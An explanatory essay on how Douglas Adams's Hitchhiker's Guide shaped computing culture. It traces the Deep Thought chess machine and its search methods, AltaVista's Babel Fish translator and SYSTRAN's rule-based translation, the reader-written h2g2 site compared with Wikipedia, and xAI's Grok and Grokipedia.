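# Douglas Adams's influence on AI culture: Deep Thought, Babel Fish, 42 and h2g2

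## Adams's Deep Thought and the chess computer named after it

Douglas Adams (1952–2001) was an English comic writer, best known for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a science-fiction comedy that began as a BBC radio series in March 1978. He reworked the material for much of the rest of his life, in five novels published between 1979 and 1992, a BBC television series in 1981 and a text-based computer game in 1984. A film followed in 2005. The versions contradict one another in places, but they all begin with an Englishman called Arthur Dent escaping from Earth just before a fleet of alien bureaucrats, the Vogons, demolishes it to make room for a bypass.

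Engineers and programmers have mainly borrowed four things from the series. The Guide is an electronic travel guide to the galaxy, which Arthur's friend Ford Prefect helps to write. The Babel fish is a small creature that translates any language for whoever puts it in their ear. The computer Deep Thought and the number 42 come from the same episode.

In that episode, a race of hyper-intelligent beings builds a computer the size of a small city. Two programmers switch it on and ask for the Answer to Life, the Universe and Everything. The fictional Deep Thought replies that there is an answer, but that working it out will take seven and a half million years. Two philosophers burst in to protest that the machine will put them out of work. The computer points out that they can make a good living in the meantime by disagreeing in public about what it will say.

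Seven and a half million years later, a crowd gathers and Deep Thought gives its answer, forty-two. The people who have to announce it are appalled. Deep Thought tells them that it checked the answer thoroughly and that the problem is that they never knew the question. It cannot work out this Ultimate Question, but it can design a greater computer that will, one so large and complex that living creatures form part of its workings. That computer is Earth, which runs for ten million years until the Vogons destroy it five minutes before it finishes. Arthur, a leftover piece of the program, later pulls Scrabble tiles from a bag at random and gets "What do you get if you multiply six by nine?", which is 54. Standpoint's *Deep Thought Over Computers* (2026), a magazine piece on whether computers will ever solve chess, opens with the scene of the answer and remarks that such a poor result would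 have pleased the philosophers.

### A student project and its name

The chess machine Deep Thought came out of Carnegie Mellon University. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student from Taiwan, concluded in 1985 that the part of a chess computer that lists the possible moves could fit on one chip. The university already had a strong chess machine, Hitech, which Hans Berliner's team had built with 64 chips, one for each square of the board. Hsu refined the design of Belle, an earlier Bell Laboratories machine, and his single chip could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips together.

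*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), the builders' own account in *Scientific American*, describes what came next as a lark. Seven weeks before the 1986 North American computer championship, Hsu and three fellow students began building a machine called ChipTest from scrounged parts worth no more than $1,000. To save time, Hsu left castling and repeated positions out of the search hardware, so an ordinary workstation had to compensate. ChipTest broke even in its games that year and won every game in 1987. Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung, then found about $5,000 for a successor.

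Hsu explained the successor's name in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). He was a fan of *The Hitchhiker's Guide* at the time, and he retold the plot for the interviewer as far as 42. The team believed that their machine could become world champion, and a machine like that was, Hsu said, "certainly worth the name". (The transcript makes him a fan of the television series, but those words are an editor's insertion, so he may equally have had the novels in mind.)

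Adams's influence on the chess computer appears to be limited to its name, which was chosen out of affection and as a boast. The move generator came from Belle, and the general scheme came from a 1949 proposal by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The builders' 1990 article uses the name without explaining it.

### How the machine chose a move

In Shannon's scheme, a chess program lists every legal move it could make, every reply to each, every answer to each reply, and so on to some depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one side). It then scores each final position numerically from its own point of view and works backwards to choose its current move by the minimax rule. On its own turns it takes the highest score available, and on the opponent's turns it takes the lowest, assuming that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

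Suppose the machine looks two plies ahead and is comparing two moves, A and B, with scores counted in pawns:

| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Score for the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | first reply | +3 |
| A | second reply | +1 |
| B | takes the queen | −9 |
| B | all other replies | not examined |

The opponent would answer A with the second reply, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B captures the machine's queen, so B cannot be worth more than −9, whatever the other replies lead to. The machine therefore drops B without examining them. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) also uses a lost queen to show that one refutation is enough to reject a move. A deeper search must still examine all of the machine's answers to that refutation, in case the capture is a trap.

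According to Hsu and colleagues, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about 38, or by about six with alpha-beta pruning. At the 750,000 positions a second that Deep Thought eventually reached, a ten-ply search would take about 265 years without pruning and about 80 seconds with it. The 80-second figure assumes that the machine tries good moves first, since pruning would save nothing if it always tried the worst move first.

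A chess program that stops searching at a fixed depth can misjudge the final position. Suppose a search ends at the eighth ply, where the program wins a knight for a pawn, but the opponent would win the knight back on the ninth. The program doesn't search the ninth ply, so it chooses a line for a gain that does not exist. This "horizon effect" could make early programs throw away pieces for no apparent reason. By the 1980s almost every program dealt with it by following captures past the normal limit until the position settled.

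The team's own contribution was the singular extension, which searches deeper wherever one side has only a single good reply. A player about to lose a trapped bishop, for example, has fewer and fewer useful moves until only one is left, and the extension searches that line to its end. Hsu devised it after noticing at the 1986 championship that two other programs had played into lines where every move was forced and neither program could calculate the outcome, so whichever came out ahead was lucky. In one game the extension let the machine announce mate within 19 moves, which shocked its opponent, a master.

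The scores came from an evaluation function with about 120 adjustable parameters, which set the weight given to features such as a centrally placed piece, pawns that protect one another, or a rook on an open file. Most programmers set such weights by hand. The Deep Thought team instead collected 900 games between masters and looked for the weights that made the machine's choices best match the masters'. Their first method changed one parameter at a time, searched every position in the collection again, and kept the change if the number of matches rose. Tuning all the parameters this way would have taken years. Andreas Nowatzyk, one of the four students, found a faster method. He assumed that the position after a grandmaster's move was probably better than the positions other moves would have produced, and calculated all the weights at once from those assumed differences, which took a few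 days. The team wrote that their machine "sees far but notices little", and estimated that its evaluation function was about as good as the hand-set functions of Hitech and other leading academic programs but still behind those of the best commercial machines.

### Larsen, Denker and Kasparov

In January 1988 a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster and former contender for the world title, at a large open tournament in Long Beach, California. It won five other games, drew one and lost one, and tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles. Miles took the whole $10,000 first prize because machines were not eligible for prize money.

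The basic version of the Deep Thought chess computer had 250 chips, including two processors, on a single circuit board. By the summer of 1990, it had scored 50 percent in ten games against grandmasters under tournament conditions. Its United States Chess Federation rating was 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range. An average tournament player is rated about 1500.

Deep Thought was the first computer to beat an active, top-class grandmaster in a regulation tournament game. Histories often omit those qualifiers and call it the first computer to defeat a grandmaster, as IBM's *Deep Blue* does, but that is wrong. Hsu noted that a computer had beaten a grandmaster in 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes a side. Hitech, the rival machine down the corridor, won a match against the grandmaster Arnold Denker in 1988, before Deep Thought beat Larsen in Long Beach. Murray Campbell, who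 worked on both machines, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that Denker was "well past his prime" and held the title as an award for earlier achievements, whereas Larsen was still competing at grandmaster strength. Campbell had helped to build Deep Thought, so he had a stake in the distinction, but it seems a fair one.

In October 1989 Kasparov easily won two exhibition games in New York against an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought that searched more than two million positions a second. In 1990 its builders, three of whom had by then moved to IBM, predicted that a successor about a thousand times faster would challenge the world champion through speed alone, and that with other planned improvements it might win as soon as 1992.

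Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor, lost its first match to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu wrote that, in designing the chips for the rematch, the team put chess knowledge first and speed second. The new machine had 480 chess chips and sustained about 200 million positions a second, well short of the billion forecast in 1990. On 11 May 1997 it won the deciding game, and the match by 3.5–2.5. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credited the result to a combination of factors, including the single-chip search engine, large-scale parallel hardware, search extensions and a complex evaluation function.

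### How Thought became Blue

"I couldn't use the name in IBM," Hsu said in the 2005 interview, adding that there were "other reasons" but not elaborating. Two readers' reviews of his 2002 book, *Behind Deep Blue*, give more detail. According to technicat's *Deep Thought, Deep Thought II, Deep Blue*, IBM insisted on a change largely because of the trademark, but also because a surprising number of people, including a nun, kept calling the machine "Deep Throat", the title of a 1972 pornographic film and the nickname of the secret informant in the Watergate scandal. Slashdot's *Behind Deep Blue* attributes the new name partly to this confusion, which it connects with the publicity around the 1989 Kasparov match, but doesn't mention the trademark. Both reviews report Hsu's account, so they aren't independent evidence, though he was well placed to know.

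Adams may have caused the confusion himself. Sea Lion Press describes his "Deep Thought" as a deliberate pun on "Deep Throat", the name people mistakenly used.

The new name was a nod to "Big Blue", IBM's nickname. Sources differ on when the name changed. IBM's history of the project mentions the renaming right after the hiring of Hsu and Campbell in 1989 but doesn't date it, so a reader could easily assume it happened that year. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* gives 1991, and the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion* gives 1996.

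Documents from the time rule out two of these dates, 1989 and 1996. In October 1990 the builders were still writing about Deep Thought and an unnamed "next-generation machine", and Campbell recalled that they did not yet have the name Deep Blue when they began planning at IBM. The name was public more than three years before 1996. In December 1992 a Usenet post titled *IBM Deep Blue* (Palsberg, 1992) passed on a Danish chess magazine's news that "IBM Deep Blue" would play Larsen in Copenhagen. Hsu replied within hours that the machine going to Denmark was Deep Thought II, an intermediate model running preliminary Deep Blue software, and that the real Deep Blue was still to come. The organisers still billed the machine as "Nordic Deep Blue". In his report on the match, Hsu described it as a simulation running on Deep Thought II hardware, with 14 chess processors.

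That leaves 1991 as the most likely date for the name. A post in a message-board thread, *Why are supercomputers named "Depp so-and-so"?*, gives this some support. Citing an IBM web page, the poster says that "Deep Blue Prototype" won an in-house naming contest three years after the students had settled on "Deep Thought". They did so in 1988, so the contest would have been in 1991. This evidence is second-hand, and the contemporary documents only place the name between October 1990 and December 1992. The 1996 date is explained by the finished Deep Blue's debut that year. "Renamed" is slightly misleading, because Deep Blue was a new machine with new chips, and the old machine carried its name for a few years.

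### Where the "Deep" went

When IBM named Deep Thought's successor Deep Blue, it kept "Deep" but dropped "Thought", the word that pointed to Adams's computer. "Deep" then spread as a label for strong chess programs. Fritz and Junior were commercial programs for ordinary computers, and their makers sold the versions that could use several processors at once as Deep Fritz and Deep Junior. Deep Junior drew a match with Kasparov in 2003, and Deep Fritz beat his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. The prefix came from Adams by way of Deep Blue, but by then it described the hardware a program could use, and people could use the term without having read him.

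In "deep learning", the word "deep" refers to the many layers of a neural network through which data pass between input and output, not to Deep Thought. The origin of the name DeepMind, the London AI company founded in 2010 and now part of Google, is less clear. Some people hear an echo of Deep Thought in it, which is plausible because one of the founders, Demis Hassabis, was a chess prodigy and games designer. But "deep learning" would explain the word just as well, and the allusion remains a guess unless a founder confirms it.

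### A task with a goal and a task without one

The students named their machine after a computer that fails, or at least one whose answer is of no use to anybody. Their article explains well why their own project could go better. It quotes Shannon's 1950 argument that chess suits a machine because the problem is "sharply defined", with the rules fixing the allowed moves and checkmate fixing the goal. The whole search depends on this, because it lets a program score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and carry those values back to the move it has to choose. With unlimited computing power, the program would need nothing else to choose its moves.

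Because computing power is limited, a chess computer nearly always stops searching long before checkmate. It has to rely on people's estimate of what makes a position good, which can be wrong. Hsu warned in 1999 that chess computers "optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize", which sometimes leads to play that no human would consider. In the 2005 interview he gave an example from the 1997 match. Shortly before the match, the team had raised the weights for king safety so far that scores hit their ceiling, and very bad and extremely bad positions received the same score. In the first game the machine exposed its own king. The team could recognise this as a mistake because they knew what winning was, and they could change the weights between games.

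The fictional programmers had no such check because they asked for an Answer without specifying the question. They therefore couldn't judge whether one intermediate result was better than another, or whether 42 was right. The chess team's main hope was a machine a thousand times faster. That speedup would have cut the running time of Adams's computer from 7.5 million years to 7,500, but it wouldn't have helped the programmers understand the answer.

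## The Babel fish and free translation on the web

Unlike Deep Thought, Adams's Babel fish gives its users what they want. A person with one in their ear can understand anything said in any language. Ford Prefect puts one in Arthur's ear early in the story, and the Vogons' announcements, which had sounded like gargling, turn into English. The Guide describes the fish as a small, yellow, leech-like creature that feeds on the unconscious brainwaves of the people around its host. It excretes a telepathic signal into the host's mind, made from those people's conscious thoughts and the nerve signals in the speech centres of their brains.

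The fish therefore has direct access to what a speaker means. A translation program has only the words, and has to guess the rest.

Adams follows the biology with a mock proof that God does not exist. God refuses to prove that he exists, because proof denies faith and without faith he is nothing. Man replies that something as useful as the fish could not have evolved by chance, so it proves that God exists, and therefore, by God's own argument, he doesn't. God admits that he hadn't thought of that and vanishes. Man, encouraged, goes on to prove that black is white and dies on the next zebra crossing. The joke uses the old argument from design, that a thing so well suited to its purpose must have had a designer, to conclude that the designer doesn't exist. That conclusion follows only if God is literally "nothing" without faith.

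The entry ends with the claim that the fish, by removing every barrier to communication between races and cultures, has caused more and bloodier wars than anything else in creation. In Genesis, God confuses the languages of the people building the tower of Babel so that they cannot work together. Adams reverses the story by letting people understand one another perfectly, which gives them more to fight about.

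### The service and its name

On 9 December 1997 a free translator appeared on the web at an address beginning with "babelfish". It came from the translation company SYSTRAN and Digital Equipment Corporation, the American computer maker that ran the AltaVista search engine. It translated in both directions between English and French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and users could paste in text or give the address of a web page.

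Machine translation was already available online, but users had to pay for it. According to Gaspari and Hutchins's *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation*, SYSTRAN had offered it since 1988 on Minitel, the French postal service's computer network, for about $1.20 a page. CompuServe, an American online service, later provided it to subscribers. The AltaVista translator was the first that anyone on the internet could use for free.

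The service had "Babelfish" in its web address, but its official name was plainer. Digital's launch announcement, forwarded to a mailing list as *Web Translations*, called it the "AltaVista Web Translation Service". Ament (1998), in *Babelfish*, shortened this to "AltaVista Translation Service" and gave "Babelfish" as the name of the server. Futrelle (1998), in *Babel off*, reviewed a "Translation Assistant". By 1999 AltaVista had taken up the name in the address, listing "Babelfish" among the inventions it was proud of, and its later help pages used "AltaVista Babel Fish Translation".

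Nobody seems to have recorded who chose the name, or whether Digital asked Adams. AltaVista's 1999 company page has a story about how the name AltaVista came from a badly wiped whiteboard, but none about Babelfish. There is little doubt that the name alludes to Adams's creature, though. Ament began his article with it, and The Independent's *Net gains* also traced the name to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*.

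Adams had no influence on the engineering, as with the chess machine Deep Thought. Peter Toma developed SYSTRAN in California in 1968, ten years before the radio series, from research he had begun in the late 1950s. The US Air Force, the European Commission and Xerox all used it. For the launch, Digital and SYSTRAN moved the software onto the same AlphaServer computers that ran the search engine, Tech Monitor reported. The idea of a perfect translator could also have come from elsewhere. Futrelle's review compares the service with the Universal Translator in *Star Trek* and never mentions Adams.

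### How SYSTRAN translated a sentence

The earliest translation programs looked up each word and replaced it with a foreign one. SYSTRAN instead used rule-based translation, in which the program applies rules of grammar and word choice written by people. *Systran Machine Translation Processing as an Example of Natural Language Understanding* (Pigott, 1987) follows an 86-word English sentence through the whole process into French. The sentence includes the words "Systran has already met the five basic criteria". Ian Pigott worked for the European Commission, which had been developing the system since 1976.

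The program first found where the sentence started and ended, which can be difficult because a full stop can also belong to an abbreviation such as "U.S." It joined fixed expressions such as "bears witness" into single units and looked up every word in its dictionary. Thirty-five of the 86 words could be more than one part of speech. "Met", for example, could be a past tense or a past participle, and the program used the surrounding words to tell which. It then divided the sentence into clauses and linked the words in each, identifying "Systran" as the subject of "met" and "criteria" as its object.

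The next stage, transfer, chose the French words. The usual French for "meet" is *rencontrer*, which is used for meeting a friend and would be wrong here. But the dictionary had a rule to translate "meet" as *répondre à*, literally "respond to", when its object is "criteria". After transfer, and before any French grammar was applied, Pigott's fragment read "Systran déjà répondre à le cinq de base critère". The last stage, synthesis, conjugated the verb, made the plurals agree and put the words in order, giving "Systran a déjà répondu aux cinq critères de base". That is good French, though Pigott conceded that not every sentence came out as well.

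In *Lost in translation*, a review for *The Atlantic Monthly*, Budiansky (1998) tried the web version on "Book him, Danno". In the American police series *Hawaii Five-O*, a detective uses this catchphrase to tell a colleague to charge a suspect. Babelfish correctly parsed "book" as a verb and "him" as its object, but translated the verb as *réserver*, the French for booking a table or a hotel room. The result, "Réservez-le, Danno", is grammatical but means "Reserve him, Danno".

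A rule like Pigott's that chose the police sense of "book" whenever its object was a person would fail when a concert promoter books a singer. A human reader works out the sense from knowing about detectives, because the three words alone don't settle it. Budiansky concluded that the programs' main weakness was their lack of common sense.

Short technical phrases gave the software even less context and could come out worse. Klein (1998), in *Machine Translation*, collected several examples. In German, "tape drive" became a drive made of sticking plaster, and "fair train stop", meaning a stop for a trade fair, became a just train stop. In Spanish, the "miss" in "miss distance", the distance by which a missile misses its target, became *señorita*. Klein, a professional translator, rejected the first results he saw but came to accept the service, provided that nobody called it translation, as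 a cheap way of finding out roughly what a foreign text was about.

Reviewers preferred to translate a sentence into another language and back. The Independent recalled the philosophers who complain to the fictional Deep Thought about sitting up all night arguing over God, then put "What's the good of staying up all night?" through Italian. It came back as "Which thing the bond to remain on all the night?" The word "bond" probably came from *buono*, which can mean "good" or "voucher" or "bond" in Italian. Futrelle recommended the round trip as a way to spot trouble before using a translation. It is a poor test because the user cannot see which of the two translations failed. Gaspari and Hutchins cite 2005 experiments in which machine translation researcher Harold Somers tried five free services and found that round trips revealed neither how good a system was nor how suitable a text was for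 it.

### What people used it for

*SYSTRAN on AltaVista* (1998), by Jin Yang and Elke Lange, examined the first five months of user feedback on the translation service. Yang and Lange were developers of the system, and wanted to know who the users were, what they were translating and what to improve. The service received more than 5,000 emails between January and May 1998, and by the developers' estimate 95 percent were positive. By May it was handling about 500,000 translations a day, so five months of emails equalled only about 1 percent of one day's translations. People who write in are also unlikely to be typical, so the 95 percent figure is good evidence that the service had enthusiasts but weak evidence of what other users thought.

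The usage records are more informative. Yang and Lange returned to the subject in 2003, and the two studies together give these figures, which Gaspari and Hutchins collected:

| | 1998 | November 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translations a day | 500,000 (May) | 740,218 |
| Requests for whole web pages | 42.3% (June) | 17.6% |
| Requests for pasted or typed text | 57.6% (June) | 82.4% |

By October 2000 the daily total had reached 1.3 million. More than half of the translations in May 1998 were of phrases of one or two words. People were using the translator as a dictionary, but it was badly suited to this because it offered only one equivalent for each word. Anyone who looked up "book" could not tell that they had received only one of its senses. Yang and Lange considered adding a separate button for looking up words, but Gaspari (2007), in *The Role of Online MT in Webpage Translation*,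 found that the service still had no such button.

The texts people submitted ranged from chatroom jargon to pornography. Some people used the service to learn languages, which its makers had not expected. Others entered idioms, or translated text into another language and back, for fun. The developers discouraged this, although Klein noticed that SYSTRAN's own publicity promised lots of fun with the mistranslations. A few users threatened legal action over errors.

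Ten years after the launch, Gaspari and Hutchins wrote that researchers still knew almost nothing about the people using free translators. Gaspari's thesis has some data on 104 students at British universities who had used such services. Of these, 100 had wanted to understand something written by others, and only four had used the services solely to make themselves understood. Sixty-five had looked up single words. Just over a third rated the translations "poor", and 28 percent rated them "good".

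Gaspari also ran an experiment that makes the users' own judgements harder to trust. Volunteers looked for basic information, such as a telephone number, on five Italian websites. Those who used free translators tended to do worse than a control group who knew no Italian and had no translator, yet they were more confident in their answers. The control group had only 18 members, so the difference in performance should be treated with caution. But a fluent-looking page could plausibly discourage someone from checking the original.

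AltaVista's help page recommended proper grammar and warned against slang and long sentences. Babel Fish would translate about 150 words at a time, and users should expect to "grasp the general intent of the original", not to get a polished translation. Arthur Dent's fish, by contrast, can translate Vogon officials however they speak.

The makers' caution also reversed Adams's joke that wars come from people understanding one another too well. Four days after the launch, Erik, a student at MIT, posted a program that sent email through the translator. He disclaimed all responsibility if somebody used it to invite a person in France for coffee and a translation mistake started a world war.

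### From Babel Fish to translating earphones

Yahoo acquired AltaVista in 2003 by buying AltaVista's new owner, the advertising company Overture. On 27 April 2006 it relaunched the translator as Yahoo! Babel Fish, which by then covered 38 combinations of source and target language. In May 2012 Yahoo replaced it with Microsoft's Bing Translator and redirected visitors there. A year later the old address led to Yahoo's home page.

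By the time Babel Fish closed, the field was moving away from handwritten rules. In 1998, Budiansky had described a statistical alternative from researchers at IBM. They gave a computer the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which appear in both English and French, and had it count which French words appeared in the translations of sentences containing "dog". *Chien* came out far ahead. The program chose the most probable translation of each word, then tried the words in different orders and kept the most likely sequence. Budiansky said this method translated up to 50 percent of sentences correctly, compared with about 65 percent for systems like Babelfish, but did not describe the test behind either number. More text and faster computers improved the statistical method, and neural networks trained on translated examples later overtook both statistical and rule-based systems.

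Meanwhile "Babel fish" had become a common name for the goal itself. The Economist titled a 2006 article on translation technology *How to build a Babel fish*, and in January 2025 researchers at Meta opened a paper in *Nature* with the aim of creating the Babel Fish, which they defined as a tool for translating speech between any two languages. Their system, SeamlessM4T, takes in speech in 101 languages and translates it into speech in 36. In speech-to-speech translation, it scored up to 23 percent higher than the best earlier systems, which chained separate programs together, on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human's. The fish gives engineers a shared picture of success, but they had been working on speech translation since the 1980s and would have wanted the same thing without it.

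Earphones have since made machine translation more like the Babel fish. Apple added live translation to some of its AirPods in September 2025, starting with five languages, and in December Google began testing a version for ordinary headphones that covered more than 70. Both need a phone to do the translating. They also lag behind the speaker, partly because languages order their words differently. Japanese usually puts the verb at the end, so a person or machine interpreting it into English often has to wait for the verb or guess it. The streaming version of Meta's system runs about two seconds behind.

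The fish would not need to wait, because it picks up the thought along with the words, whereas translation earphones still work from sound. A current system that has processed the preceding conversation can usually determine whether "book him" refers to a suspect or a singer, which Babelfish could not do in 1998. If those are the first words spoken, the system has to guess, as a human interpreter would.

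## h2g2 and the idea of a guide written by its readers

The Guide, the source of Adams's account of the Babel fish, is an electronic book the size of a large paperback. History of Information's *Douglas Adams's Fictional Vision of the Electronic Book and the Internet* notes that it receives updates over the "Sub-Etha", Adams's galactic network. The Guide has many omissions and errors, but it outsells the respectable *Encyclopaedia Galactica* because it is slightly cheaper and has the words "Don't Panic" on its cover. Ford Prefect, one of its roving researchers, gathers material on Earth while stranded there for fifteen years. His editor cuts most of it, and the entry changes from "Harmless" to "Mostly harmless".

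In Adams's fiction, the Guide comes from a commercial publisher with a head office, editors, and researchers on expenses. Journalists have tended to describe it as more open than that. Salon (2000) described it as written by the galactic hitchhikers themselves, and The Economist's *Wikipedia is 20, and its reputation has never been higher* described it as open to contributions from anyone. One of the later novels does say, as a joke about publishing, that most of the work is done by passing strangers who wander into the empty offices during very long lunch breaks. h2g2, the website based on the Guide, took the idea seriously and had its readers write the entries.

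### The Earth edition

Adams co-founded The Digital Village, the London media company that launched h2g2 on 28 April 1999. The name abbreviates *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as two h's and two g's. Members, called Researchers, would write about the places they lived in and whatever else they knew, and their entries would build up into a guide to Earth. Adams, who joined as user number 42, told The Irish Times in *`Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy' lands on Net* that he was surprised to find, 21 years on, that the web was "perfect for a thing such as" the Guide.

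Adams also wanted people to be able to carry the guide around. TV Tropes, a fan-written site, quotes the hope for devices that "combine palmtop computers with cellphones with Internet devices with GPS systems". In December 1999 the company announced a version for early internet phones.

By October 2000 the company had more than 40 employees, but like many internet companies, it ran out of money around the end of the year. Some staff worked without pay until the BBC took over the site in early 2001. The BBC relaunched it in March, and its director of new media, Ashley Highfield, called it a step towards "engaging with" audiences instead of "broadcasting to" them. The BBC dropped the phone version because it believed its licence did not let it deliver services by telephone. *Hitch-hiker's Guide to the Galaxy comes true* pointed out that the Guide now existed only for people sitting next to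 a PC. Adams died that May, and a mobile edition did not return until 2005.

In January 2011 the BBC announced a 25 percent cut to its online budget and put h2g2 up for sale. Not Panicking Ltd bought the site. Robbie Stamp, who had founded The Digital Village with Adams, set up the company with the owners of a chat site and a consortium of h2g2 members. The site reopened that October and still accepts new members.

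### From a draft to the Edited Guide

A Researcher's entry goes online under their name as soon as they post it. Shapshak (2001), in *A quirky legacy*, said that editors worked on every contribution before it appeared, but that seems to describe only the Edited Guide, a selection of factual entries that have passed review.

To get an entry into that selection, the author submits it to Peer Review, a public forum where other members point out mistakes and gaps. They cannot alter the text themselves, so the author decides what to change. Volunteers called Scouts recommend entries they think are ready. Under the BBC, staff then accepted or rejected each recommendation. A volunteer sub-editor edited a copy of each accepted entry, and the staff published that copy. The author's original stayed on the site, so anybody could see what the sub-editor had changed.

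Martin Belam, who worked at the BBC, discussed this arrangement in *h2g2 and Wikipedia* (2005). He had met Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, and his colleague Angela Beesley when they visited the BBC in August 2004. Wikipedia had started in January 2001, and the two sites looked alike from outside, but they differed in how they treated an author:

| | h2g2 | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may change a text | The author; a sub-editor changes a separate copy | Almost anybody, usually without registering |
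| Who approves it | Scouts and staff, for the Edited Guide only | Nobody beforehand; other editors can undo changes afterwards |
| Who holds the copyright | The author, who gives the site a non-exclusive licence | The contributors, under a free licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text |
| Personal voice and humour | Welcome | Discouraged in favour of a neutral point of view |

Beesley told the BBC staff that Wikipedia had to overcome its contributors' feeling that an article was "My Prose" and that other people's edits were an intrusion. On h2g2, an entry was its author's own prose. An h2g2 article that Belam quoted illustrates the result by comparing the two sites' entries on Middletown, Pennsylvania. Wikipedia's gave the town's area, population and median household income, $35,425. The h2g2 entry covered where to eat, what to order and which bar had the best jukebox. A visitor would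 probably get more from the h2g2 entry, but it would be harder for a stranger to check or update, because comparing the jukeboxes requires visiting the bars.

Members took Adams's humour seriously as well. One of the busiest corners of h2g2 was a campaign to rename Thursday "Thing".

### Was h2g2 a forerunner of Wikipedia?

h2g2 went online almost 21 months before Wikipedia, but other people had had similar ideas earlier. In 1993 Rick Gates proposed Interpedia, an internet encyclopedia open to contributions from anyone, which never got past the planning stage. Ward Cunningham put the first wiki, a website whose readers can edit its pages, online in 1995 for programmers to discuss software. Everything2, where members post separate articles under a shared title, opened in November 1999 as the successor to a 1998 site.

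Wikipedia came out of Nupedia, a free encyclopedia that Wales's company launched in March 2000 with Larry Sanger as editor. Volunteers wrote the articles and experts reviewed them in seven stages, a process so slow that Nupedia finished only about two dozen. Wales and Sanger started Wikipedia to produce drafts faster. They disagree about who introduced them to wikis. Sanger credits a programmer friend, Ben Kovitz, and Wales has credited an employee, Jeremy Rosenfeld. Either way, the method came from Cunningham. Neither founder appears to have credited h2g2.

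There is still a case that h2g2 influenced Wikipedia. Two American magazines covered h2g2 while Wales and Sanger were struggling with Nupedia, Salon in June 2000 and MIT Technology Review that September, in *An Earthly Prequel to a Galactic Guide* (2000). Either man could easily have learned from this coverage that members of the public would write reference articles for free. The 2004 visit to the BBC doesn't support this case, because Wikipedia was by then more than three years old.

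h2g2 came before Wikipedia but probably did not lead to it. Wikipedia was different because strangers could rewrite one another's text and anyone could reuse it, and h2g2 allowed neither. h2g2 also reviewed articles before endorsing them, and in this respect it was closer to Nupedia, the model that Wikipedia's founders were trying to escape. The Economist opened its article on Wikipedia's twentieth birthday with the young Adams lying drunk in a field near Innsbruck in 1971 and dreaming up the Guide, but this shows only that the resemblance is easy to see in hindsight.

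h2g2's influence on the BBC is better documented. The BBC reused its software, called DNA after Adams's initials, for other community sites, including an archive of people's memories of the Second World War. According to Belam, h2g2 was also among the first BBC communities to have "reactive" moderation, in which moderators look only at what users report. By 2005 its members were nervous about Wikipedia. The BBC had a history of closing sites that duplicated something available elsewhere, and one member warned that any appearance of being the same as Wikipedia was "a dangerous thing".

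### Grok and the Guide

In November 2023 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok, a chatbot it said was modeled on the Guide. *Announcing Grok* (2023) described the chatbot as intended to answer almost anything "and, far harder, even suggest what questions to ask". The Guide doesn't suggest questions in Adams's story. xAI seems to have combined it with Earth, the computer meant to find the Ultimate Question.

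Grok's name comes from Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" as a verb meaning to understand intuitively, as The Conversation explained, whereas the chess machine Deep Thought was named after Adams's computer. xAI said it took the product's character from Adams. Grok would have wit and "a rebellious streak", and would answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refused. Its access to current posts on X, Musk's social network, also resembles the Guide's Sub-Etha updates, although xAI didn't make the comparison. The rest of the announcement covers the training system, test scores and research plans, and shows no sign of Adams's influence. Grok was an ordinary language model with a personality partly borrowed from a book. The Guide can give false or contradictory information, and xAI warned that Grok could too.

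### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, on 27 October 2025. It began with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, and Fortune (2025) reported that he considered even version 0.1 better.

Open Source For You quotes Musk's promise to rename Grokipedia "Encyclopedia Galactica" when it is good enough, which he admitted was a "long way" off. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, in which scholars compile an encyclopedia to preserve knowledge through a coming dark age. Musk seems to have Asimov in mind. In a post quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says Grokipedia Will Be Renamed Encyclopedia Galactica*, he proposed distributing copies around the solar system in case civilisation collapses. Adams borrowed the title for the Guide's stuffy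 rival, so it would be an odd choice for a company that claimed the Guide as its model if Musk meant Adams's version.

Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia, whose free licence permits copying. A company would generally need each author's permission to copy h2g2 this way. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia's launch version and found that 56 percent of articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. They also used a language model to turn passages from both encyclopedias into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it. Some articles without the notice repeated Wikipedia word for word, and one kept a typing error.

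Grokipedia's sources were worse than Wikipedia's. Of all Grokipedia articles, 5.5 percent cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6 percent of the matching Wikipedia articles. This test favours Wikipedia, whose editors avoid the sites on their own list, and Triedman does part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected with Wikipedia. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used reliability scores based on outside ratings. The lowest-rated sites made up only 0.03 percent of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's.

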